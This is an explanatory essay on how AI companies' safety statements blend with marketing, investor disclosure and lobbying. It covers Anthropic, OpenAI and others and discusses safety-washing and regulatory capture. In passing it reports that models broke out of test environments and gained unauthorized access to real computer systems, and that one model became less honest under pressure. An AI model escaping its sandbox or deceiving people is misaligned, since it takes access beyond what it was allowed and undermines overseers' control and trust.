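# Separating AI safety communication from commercial, investor and governance messaging in AI companies

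## Whom do AI companies address when they speak about safety?

Companies that develop advanced AI publish a good deal about its dangers and their own precautions. Safety communication covers any such public statement, from a 200-page technical report to a remark in an interview. Five of the best-known developers are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and Elon Musk's xAI. All five also sell AI, need money to build it, and have views on how governments should regulate it. They talk about safety to customers, shareholders, legislators, recruits and researchers, often in the same words and through the same few people. To interpret such a statement, an outsider needs to know who wrote it, for whom, and what consequences the company would face if it were wrong.

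### The main kinds of document

The most technical kind of safety communication is the system card, which a company publishes with a new model to report its tests, known problems and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, is more than 200 pages long. It covers knowledge useful for weapons, hacking ability, resistance to misuse, honesty and the model's apparent welfare, then spends about forty pages on performance in coding, science and office work. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house.

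A frontier safety framework is a standing policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what the company will do if it finds them. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them.

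Under that policy Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, a reasoned assessment of how much danger its models pose at the time. Much of the content overlaps with the system cards, but the report must also include an overall judgement, including whether the benefits of the models justify the risks. Under Anthropic's written procedure, experts on the staff assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models, and the board hears of the decision afterwards. If the case for going ahead leans heavily on the argument that other companies' systems pose the danger anyway, the report also needs approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with the power to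 choose most of the directors.

Companies began publishing these documents voluntarily, but some of the documents now have a counterpart required by law. In 2025 California enacted Senate Bill 53, whose main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a transparency report with each new model. A system card can serve as that report. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. Anthropic describes much of the new framework as an evolution of practices it had followed for years. The two documents are similar, but the statutory penalty for breaking a framework presumably applies to the one published under the law.

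The central document for investors is the prospectus, a legal document that describes a company before a share sale and, in the United States, forms part of the registration statement, Form S-1. Annual reports, which Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have long filed, update the same sort of information. Both kinds of document contain risk factors, a list of what could harm the company and its investors. In Anthropic's filing, that list takes up about 94 of roughly 300 pages (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, but no agency certifies it as true. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus."

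Securities law limits what a company can tell investors even more tightly before it files publicly. When Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, it relied on Rule 135, which permits little beyond a short list of facts about a planned offering. The company added that it had not yet set the price or number of shares and that the notice was not an offer to sell.

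Advertisements, launch announcements, and executives' essays and interviews are worded much more loosely than risk reports. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An executive can give such a number in an interview without any of the drafting and review that a risk report goes through.

Companies also write to lawmakers, testify before them, and endorse or oppose bills. For example, California State Assembly committee staff listed Anthropic as a supporter of SB 53, along with labor and AI safety groups.

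Practice differs between companies, but in the United States the usual pattern is roughly this:

| Kind | Who writes and approves it | Main audience | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Research and safety staff write; management releases | Researchers, customers, regulators | Public criticism; a California penalty for some false statements |
| Frontier safety framework | Safety and policy staff write; executives or the board approve | Governments, researchers, staff | The company can revise a voluntary one; California can penalize a breach of a compulsory one |
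| Risk report | Staff experts write; top executives approve | The public, the board, outside reviewers | As for a system card |
| Prospectus, annual report | Executives, finance staff and lawyers write; executives and directors sign | Investors | Investor lawsuits, regulators' action, prosecution for deliberate fraud |
| Advertisement | Marketing staff write; lawyers often check | Customers and users | Action by consumer-protection agencies or competitors, unless the claim is too vague to test |
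| Executive essay or interview | The executive, often with communications staff | The public, recruits, officials | Mostly embarrassment; legal trouble if it misleads investors |
| Submission to lawmakers | Policy staff, lobbyists, lawyers | Legislators and officials | Lost credibility; a knowing lie under oath is a crime |

California's SB 53 applies across the rows because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. On its wording, a statement in an interview could count as much as one in a system card. The consequences are modest, though. Statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds are exempt, only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which legislators cut from $10 million. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter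 of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

### Four purposes, sometimes in one sentence

A company may speak about safety for four purposes. It may want to inform people so that they can judge a danger or protect themselves from it. It may want to sell, using commercial messaging to win customers, users, partners or recruits. It may want to raise money through investor communication, which means statements to people who hold or may buy its shares or debt. Or it may want to influence the rules or win trust in how the company is run. Governance messaging covers both of these aims, because a company that seems to control itself well can more easily argue about how others should control it.

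A single sentence about safety can affect several audiences differently, and the company never has to decide which effect it intended. Suppose a company says, "Our model is the safest for business." A researcher can read this as a claim about test results and ask which tests. A bank's head of security sees a reason to buy. A fund manager may infer that big customers will stay and lawsuits will be rare, and pay more for the shares. A senator's aide may conclude that the company already behaves well, so a new law is unnecessary, or that the law should copy what the company does.

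Company documents openly mix these purposes. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) issued a 14-page overview, named Transparency Hub, of how it was meeting its voluntary commitments. The overview covers catastrophic risk and testing by government institutes, but also the security features of the enterprise plan, Pfizer's use of Claude in cancer research, and the company's endorsement of a bill in Congress. Some of this mixing has an innocent explanation, since Anthropic was reporting on eight sets of commitments at once and presented the customer stories as evidence that it was keeping two of them. That does not as easily explain why the company describes a product for universities as "backed by Anthropic's commitment to safety," which presents safety as a product feature.

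The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also contains a little commercial messaging. Its second paragraph mentions that the model also powers Claude Security, a product available to all enterprise customers, and its summary ends with cost savings in coding. But in the same summary Anthropic reports two findings that would be out of place in an advertisement. The model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and the company now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) as low rather than very low.

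OpenAI's 2026 publications about its Astra model show how hard it can be to separate safety communication from commercial messaging. On August 7, before Astra's release, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in the model. It said it was sharing this to be transparent with the public and with the safety and security communities. Network defenders could use that warning, and prospective customers could use it as advance notice of a very capable product. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduced Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed and, in the next sentence, as its first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is proportioned like a sales page. It leads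 with scientific feats, speed and price, and safety is one of several headings.

Safety frameworks also mix safety communication with policy advocacy. Anthropic's policy contains recommendations for the whole industry, and the company states that it uses them to plan its public policy work. That work seems to have had results. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, reports that company frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill would formalize practices that it and many other developers already followed, which both supported the bill and reflected well on Anthropic.

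### Truth, sincerity and benefit

Arguments about AI companies' safety statements often conflate three questions: whether the statement is true, whether the speaker believes it, and whether it benefits the company. Any combination of answers is possible.

Suppose the company that claims to have "the safest model for business" tested its model and five rivals for harmful answers, and its own did best. The claim is true on that test but may be false on another, such as one for leaking customers' data. The sales director who repeats it may sincerely believe it without having read the results, and an engineer may wrongly think the test is worthless. The claim brings in customers in all these cases. An outsider who knows that it does has learned something about why the company publicized the result, but still has to look at the test to find out how the model did.

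Sincerity is the hardest of the three to judge, because people in the same company can believe different things. At Anthropic, staff experts draft a risk report, the chief executive approves it, and someone in sales may later quote a line from it to a customer. Each of them could have a different opinion of that line. Asking what a particular person believed at a particular time is usually more useful than asking what "the company" believes.

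Someone has a conflict of interest when they must judge something and stand to gain from one of the possible answers. Even an honest auditor has one if they own shares in a client. Anthropic sets limits on such conflicts for outside reviewers of its risk reports. The reviewing organization, the individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone who works there. The policy adds that a reviewer's income and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. No Anthropic employee could meet these conditions, including the experts who draft the reports and the chief executive who approves them. Anthropic acknowledges that work on its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities."

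In securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would weigh it in a decision. A flaw that could drive away the company's largest customers is material, but a wrong date in a system card is not. Because the test is based on importance to investors, a danger that falls mainly on people who are neither customers nor shareholders can be grave without clearly being material. SB 53 uses "materially" for false statements about catastrophic risk but does not define it, so a court would have to decide to whom the falsehood must matter.

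### What "separation" can mean

People who want companies to separate safety communication from their other messages may have any of four arrangements in mind.

Using separate documents is the easiest kind of separation to achieve. A company can keep product news out of its system cards, as it already keeps nearly everything out of a Rule 135 notice. Readers then know what each document is for. But the same people can write both documents, and a company can strike a different tone in each. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wants to "sound as much as possible like a normal company" in its prospectus, and that the prospectus plays down the danger.

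Separating staff would mean that the people who write and approve safety reports have no part in sales, fundraising or lobbying. A firewall is a set of rules that requires this separation. Anthropic's procedure for risk reports achieves about half of this separation, because specialists write the draft but the chief executive, who is also responsible for revenue, gives final approval.

Safety team members who own company shares gain when the share price rises, even if they never meet a salesperson. To separate incentives, a company has to change what people earn or own, or what they risk by giving an unwelcome answer. Anthropic describes the members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust as financially disinterested, which is a separation of this kind. However, the trustees do not write the safety reports and normally receive them after the chief executive has approved them.

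An outside check leaves the company's staff and their motives as they are and has someone else examine the result. It is the only one of the four arrangements that bears directly on whether a statement is true. How much it can show depends on when it happens and who decides to hold it. Anthropic says it is working toward regular public reviews of its risk reports, but its policy requires a full review in only two situations. The first is when the Trust requests one, and the Trust may choose to keep that review private. The second is when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust decides whether that much is missing.

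## How can a safety statement help to sell AI?

A business that buys an AI model can rarely test for everything that might go wrong, so it has to trust the seller to some extent. A reputation for safety makes a seller easier to trust, and may also help it stand out from rivals and hire scarce researchers. Some critics think that even a warning of catastrophe helps to sell AI, because it implies that the product must be very powerful.

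### Reassurance, contrast and recruitment

A bank that offers its customers a chatbot worries about leaked records, bad financial advice and abuse by hackers. Before it signs a contract, someone in its security or legal department usually has to approve the supplier, and that person wants a document on file in case the chatbot later goes wrong. A system card or published safety policy meets that need, so it can help the sale without exaggerating anything.

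"Safety" means different things to a bank buying AI and to people who worry about AI catastrophes. A model that never leaks a customer's records might still help someone build a weapon, and a company that does excellent research on rogue AI might sell a chatbot that gives terrible mortgage advice. Buyers who hear that a company is serious about safety may assume it is good at both kinds when they have evidence of only one.

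Safety can also set a company apart from its competitors. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026) recounts that Anthropic has pitched itself as the most responsible of the leading AI companies since its founders left OpenAI to start it. In February 2026, Anthropic used a version of that pitch in Super Bowl commercials that mocked chatbots carrying advertising and promised that Claude would carry none. Fortune (2026) quoted two marketing commentators who admired the campaign. Mark Ritson thought it was the first effective brand strategy from any AI company. Scott Galloway pointed out that OpenAI could not easily answer because it had already signaled that it would rely on advertising to meet its growth targets. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the commercial "dishonest" and "deceptive."

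Those commercials were about trust and privacy, not catastrophe. But another article in Fortune (2026) described the two companies' rivalry as increasingly a contest between accounts of who deserves trust. Galloway's point probably applies more widely: a promise distinguishes a company best when its rivals would lose money by copying it.

Recruits are a third audience. Some of the most sought-after AI researchers believe that AI could be catastrophic and will not work for a company they consider reckless. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products," and joined Anthropic within weeks. One move is weak evidence, since people change jobs for many reasons. Unlike customers, recruits soon see how the company works from the inside, so a company that exaggerates its caution to them risks public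 resignations.

### Safety-washing

A company is safety-washing when it presents itself or its product as safer, or more committed to safety, than the facts support. The word is modeled on "greenwashing," which was first applied to hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the sake of the environment and saved money on laundry by doing so.

A company can use safety to sell AI without lying. It might choose whichever theory of safety suits its business and work only on that. It might use the word "safety" for something easier, such as stopping a chatbot from being hateful, when its audience has larger dangers in mind. It might set up a safety team and show it off to journalists while giving it little power. It might also encourage the idea that people who worry about dangerous AI are cranks.

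OpenAI's Superalignment team is a fairly good example of a celebrated but weak team. In July 2023 OpenAI announced that the team would work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Less than a year later both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved it. One of them, Leike, said the team had struggled to get computing power. The promise may well have been sincere, but the company got the publicity at once and had four years to deliver the computing power, which left plenty of time for other priorities to come first.

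Playing down the danger of AI can be just as useful to a company. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed fears of human extinction as nonsense. He seemed entirely sincere, but Meta still stood to gain, because customers who think AI is harmless have one less reason to hesitate before buying it.

Besides misleading customers, safety-washing may lead people to work for or invest in a company they would otherwise avoid. And if a reassuring label attracts as many customers as real precautions would, the company has less reason to pay for the precautions.

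### Can a warning of danger sell the product?

Critics accuse AI companies of understating danger through safety-washing, but also of exaggerating it. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) gives the most careful account of how exaggeration could help sell AI. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that the industry has spent enormous sums on a still speculative business model, which will pay off only if people adopt AI throughout their working and private lives. People will do that only if they think the technology is extraordinarily good. Saying that AI could end civilization makes it sound extraordinary, and presumably able to handle routine tasks such as work emails.

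Serazio writes that warnings about AI are part of the sale, "intentional or not," and that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising. His argument does not depend on anyone lying, because a company can make money by talking about a real risk.

Others make a bolder claim about motive. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour reads the warnings as a claim by insiders that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. He adds that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull The Plug, calls the practice "criti-hype," meaning exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology's power. Supporting a charge about motive requires evidence of what the speakers intend, while Serazio's argument requires only evidence of how audiences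 react.

All these arguments depend on buyers concluding that a dangerous model is worth buying, and this is their weak step. It holds up well for hacking, because a model that can break into computers can also find the security holes a company needs to fix, so a warning about the danger also describes a useful product. It holds up less well for extinction, because no customer wants a model that can cause it, and a machine that escapes its makers' control does not sound like a reliable assistant. Buyers would have to reason loosely that a terrifying model must be clever, and that a clever model must be useful for office work. Some may do so, but this takes much more inference than the hacking case.

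Some people who want AI to succeed think the warnings are bad for business. *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (Smith, 2026) compares the industry to a company whose microwave cooks dinner perfectly but also paralyzes the family and might kill everyone. In April 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, asked industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric at a time when some of them faced personal attacks (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better*). OpenAI would have little reason to ask competitors to sound less alarming if it thought alarm was good for sales.

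Serazio's own research also gives some reason to doubt that fear of extinction sells AI products. He studied more than seventy recent AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The advertisers suggest using AI to organize a book club, write a child's fan letter or help with a eulogy. If fear of extinction sold products, advertisers would probably use it more. Perhaps fear works mainly on investors, officials and journalists, who care more than the average customer about how powerful AI will become.

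### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

People have suspected AI companies of using danger for publicity since at least February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any opening with several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI released only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. It said people might use the full version to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam, and called the limited release an experiment in responsible disclosure. Some researchers accused OpenAI of hype and complained that they could not check or build on work they could not see.

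OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. In those nine months, it had found no strong evidence of misuse, and two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published a copy of about the same size. The worry was premature but not unfounded, since people later used better language models for spam and fake articles.

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 would have been an odd sales technique, because OpenAI was then a nonprofit with nothing to sell. The attention may have helped it in other ways. OpenAI created a for-profit arm a month after the announcement, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. But the model was impressive enough to interest an investor without the warning. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, went on to lead Anthropic.

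Other companies have also announced a model while withholding it from the public. Google presented its image generator Imagen in May 2022 without releasing the code or a public demonstration, citing misuse and social bias, and offered a version to business customers about a year later. In June 2023 Meta withheld Voicebox, a system that imitates a voice from a short sample, and in March 2024 OpenAI did much the same with a tool named Voice Engine. Each announcement advertised the company's technical skill as well as its restraint. Meta largely dismissed talk of extinction, so a company can evidently withhold a model over ordinary fears of fraud and scandal, without holding a grand theory of AI risk or planning to profit from one.

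### Claude Mythos Preview

The same pattern returned on a much larger scale on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to put on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to match it soon and wanted to give defenders a head start. It gave access to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

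Anthropic backed up the claim with three examples:

- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, which let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it;
- a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem;
- a chain of flaws in Linux, the software on most of the world's servers, which let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

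The programs' maintainers have fixed all three flaws, which is good evidence that they were real. The figure of "thousands" depended more on Anthropic's word at the time, because the company was withholding most of the details until the flaws were fixed. For many of them, it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would let it prove later what it had known in April.

Later events made the general claim more believable. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, as MPR News reported. In September, OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability "Critical", which also supported the claim. OpenAI had its own product to promote, but it had no incentive to make Anthropic's April warning look reasonable.

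In April, Altman had called the restricted release "clearly incredible marketing," according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He compared it to telling people that a bomb was about to fall on them and then offering to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million." He also argued that some people use safety as an excuse to keep AI in few hands, and said that OpenAI would lean toward broader release. Altman competes with Anthropic for customers, and his own company had given a similar warning about GPT-2. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, had less at stake. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, he wrote that the restriction sounded necessary to him, though he had little to go on besides what Anthropic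 had published.

Altman's comparison is partly apt. Anthropic told the world's largest software companies that attackers would soon have a dangerous new tool, and lent them the same tool for defense. Once the free usage ran out, participants could continue at $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $125 per million tokens of output. Outsiders would struggle to tell an honest effort to protect critical software from a free trial for very large customers. The $100 million in credits also probably cost Anthropic less than $100 million, since the company presumably charges more for usage than it spends to provide it.

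Comparable models went on general sale about two months later. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to a restricted group on June 9, according to the personal website mythos.one. Both ran on the same model, but Fable 5 passed risky requests, such as those about hacking or biology, to an older and weaker one. The quick release seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that defending the world's software might take years, but Anthropic had also said in April that it hoped to sell models of this class once it had safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs. Whether it kept to its reasoning therefore depends mostly on how well those safeguards worked.

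The warnings may also have lost Anthropic some business. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had shut down the company's flagship models by June 16, and describes this as a case of Anthropic's warnings being turned against it. The interruption was temporary, and in October Anthropic was offering newer Mythos models to vetted security professionals under a program with three levels of access. But a company that describes its product as a danger to national security is likely to attract the government's attention as well as customers'.

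### The "hard questions" advertisement

In July 2026, Anthropic addressed AI risk in a television commercial made by the advertising agency Mother. It ran during the World Cup quarterfinal between Argentina and Switzerland. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the commercial opens with a burning house, and then a voice asks whether people can trust AI, over what looks like surveillance footage of a crowd. Another voice asks who will hit the brakes if necessary, and the picture cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. The commercial then turns hopeful and closes with the line "There's hope in hard questions."

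In *Inviting hard questions*, published on July 9, 2026, Anthropic invited the public to send in questions about jobs, families, science and danger. Its stated purpose was to find out what worries people and to answer them. It had already surveyed 52,000 Americans and 81,000 Claude users. It promised to report the specific actions it was taking in response and to be clear about where it might fall short of its goals.

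The online reaction to the ad was harsh. One widely shared post mocked the idea of using a half-second shot of gravestones to raise the question of stopping a superintelligence. Altman wrote that he had thought the ad was satire. Landymore accused Anthropic of feigning concern to persuade people that it was the industry's good guy, and Fast Company's *Advertising isn’t the answer to Anthropic’s hard questions* made a similar complaint. The trade press was kinder. Hall (2026), in *Mother’s new Anthropic ad*, found the film "pretty captivating" and gave it a creative score of 8.

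These critics object that Anthropic used a grave question about its own conduct to create a mood. They do not accuse it of saying anything false, and the commercial contains very little that could be false. Viewers learn that the company has thought about who would hit the brakes, but not who would. They may come away feeling that Anthropic is trustworthy, but they have no more reason to think so than before.

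The company's promise to publish what it does about people's questions is more substantial, because outsiders can check whether the reports appear and whether they include any failures. If they do, the campaign will have given the public some information as well as promoted the company's image.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Two months later, on September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry, giving up a financial stake in the company. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of text. He warned that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He added that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing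 stunt.

The Anthropic researcher who quit made a narrower case against AI companies than the headlines suggested. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought their safety work was inadequate to the competitive pressure, but did not call it fake. He said researchers who could see the hazards carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he worried about what it would do later because he thought a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

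Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares outright. Coxon left after four months, so he gave up all of his. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. He kept shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and a warning that made all of AI sound powerful could in theory raise their value. But he had accused OpenAI by name of irresponsibility, and his posts could easily have encouraged lawmakers to restrict it. It therefore seems unlikely that he gave up his Anthropic shares in the hope of a gain on his OpenAI shares.

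The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Jacob Coxon. "Jacob is correct here," Hubinger wrote, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought the company was doing what it could, but said it had no plan yet for making a superintelligent system do what people intend and was not clearly on track to find one. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate." According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building.

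The July commercial asked who would hit the brakes, but Hubinger, a senior employee, later replied that the company had no plan for the problem that might require braking. Jones still called the exchange criti-hype. Others heard a threat, as in Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. If reassurance, confession and resignation all count as marketing, it is hard to name anything an AI company's employee could do that would not count.

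Jones also complained that Coxon and Hubinger offered no evidence for their predictions. It is fair to ask anyone who predicts extinction for evidence, and a number such as 10% is a personal estimate rather than a measurement. The escapes from test environments that summer were some evidence that companies can lose control of their models, but far from proof that anyone will die. But this complaint is about whether the warning is true, and does not help to show that Coxon was selling something.

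His posts got more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's resignation in 2024. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, doubts that they drew more attention because his argument was better. More senior people had said similar things since 2023, and by September 2026 the public had turned against the AI industry over its data centers. Lichtenberg also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim, true or false, seems more plausible because people keep hearing it.

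### What the marketing theory has to explain

The simplest reply to the critics is that AI companies did not invent the danger to sell chatbots, because fear of AI is older than they are. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine smarter than people would be the last invention they need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Eliezer Yudkowsky warned about AI for years before DeepMind, the oldest of the leading laboratories, existed. But a company can use an old fear as easily as a new one, so this reply does little to answer Serazio.

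The companies also pay safety researchers, delay releases and publish unflattering findings, which would make little sense if their concern about safety were only for show. How strongly these measures suggest sincere concern depends on their net cost to the company, and some, such as Anthropic's free usage for large software companies, also bring in business.

Not everyone who would profit from the warnings makes them. If talk of doom reliably sold AI, Meta would presumably have adopted it too. The warnings also don't follow the companies' need for money very closely. Amodei's best-known essay of 2024 was optimistic about what AI could do for medicine and poverty, though Anthropic was raising money at the time. Events since then offer weaker support for this defense. In January 2026 Amodei published a 19,000-word essay on the dangers of AI, and Anthropic filed for its share sale within five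 months.

Other people have made personal sacrifices to repeat the warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risk. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticize it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later let him keep them. Acts like these, and Coxon's, are costly signals, believable because an insincere person would be unlikely to make such sacrifices. The open letter that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed in July 2026, asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development, is weaker evidence because the signatories kept their jobs and shares.

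Coxon gave another reason to doubt that the fear is for show. Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI* reports his claim that executives and senior researchers often sound measured in public and more frightened in private. People using fear to sell would do the opposite. This is one man's account of private conversations, but it fits Lehane's request for calmer language.

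Together, these replies make it very likely that many of the people who issue warnings believe them. Serazio never denied this, so the replies do little to weaken his argument. A sincere warning can still bring in money, and finding out whether it does requires evidence about customers rather than about the speakers' motives.

### How much does safety sell?

Little of this evidence measures the effect of safety statements on sales. Ritson and Galloway's praise for the Super Bowl campaign is professional opinion, and Hall's score of 8 is for creativity. Coxon's 100 million views show that people were interested, but not that they bought anything. Anthropic's revenue has grown very fast while the company has talked about danger, but its models also became much better over the same period, which alone gave businesses good reason to buy them.

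A proper test of whether a safety message helps to sell AI would offer similar buyers the same model at the same price, with and without the message, and compare how many signed up. A second version could replace the reassurance with a warning, since the two may well have opposite effects. Both versions would have to separate large businesses from ordinary users.

Research on other products gives a rough idea of how reassurance affects buyers. In an American survey by the food marketing firm C.O.nxt, more than half of consumers said that claims about animal welfare and "natural" production on meat, dairy and egg packaging made them more likely to buy. These were stated intentions about groceries, which shoppers choose in seconds and without being able to visit the farm. A bank choosing an AI supplier has more at stake and can run its own tests, so it may pay less attention to a safety statement.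 But no bank can test for the dangers that Coxon and Hubinger described.

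## How do safety statements serve lobbying and political aims?

Lawmakers are usually less able than a bank to check what an AI company tells them, and the rules they write also bind the company's competitors. A company can therefore gain by stressing the danger of AI to get rules that hurt its rivals more than itself, or by stressing its own caution to avoid binding rules, and critics accuse AI companies of both.

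### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a law or agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could run an airline and had not approved a new major carrier since 1938.

Safety rules can protect large companies without banning anyone, because some compliance costs are the same for every company. Suppose the law requires an annual audit that costs $10 million. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 2% of it on the audit. Anthropic would spend about 0.015%, based on its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026.

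Regulatory capture can happen without anyone lying. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that bans on Sunday alcohol sales had two sets of supporters: Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold more when the shops were shut. An AI company can play both roles. Its leaders may sincerely fear catastrophe and also benefit from the rules they recommend, and those rules may still be good ones.

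In October 2023, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, said that large companies were stoking fear of extinction to get laws that would damage open-source competitors, which let anyone download and modify their models. Two years later, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering."

OpenAI was an early target of the opposite charge, that companies profess concern while resisting binding rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency to license the most powerful models. A month later Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the EU's AI Act.

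### What the companies did about four proposals

If either charge is right, it should be visible in how companies responded to legislation. Four proposals drew the most attention in the United States in 2024 and 2025. The last was pre-emption, a federal law that would override state laws on the same subject.

| Proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Sought amendments, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
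| SB 53, California, 2025 | Endorsed | Asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead | Its trade groups opposed it | Called it a step in the right direction; its trade groups opposed it |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Criticized an early version, supported the signed one | Supported the signed version | Its trade groups opposed it | Its trade groups opposed it |
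| Federal pre-emption, 2025 | Opposed a ban on state laws with no federal standard | Asked for pre-emption | Asked for pre-emption | Lobbied for a ban on state laws |

SB 1047 would have required safety plans and a means of shutting models down, and would have exposed developers to lawsuits over catastrophes. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so nearly every startup would have been exempt. This design would have done little to help the largest companies hold back small rivals, so that aim would have given them little reason to ask for the law. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, wrote to the bill's author that it would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that Congress should deal with the matter. Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September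 2024.

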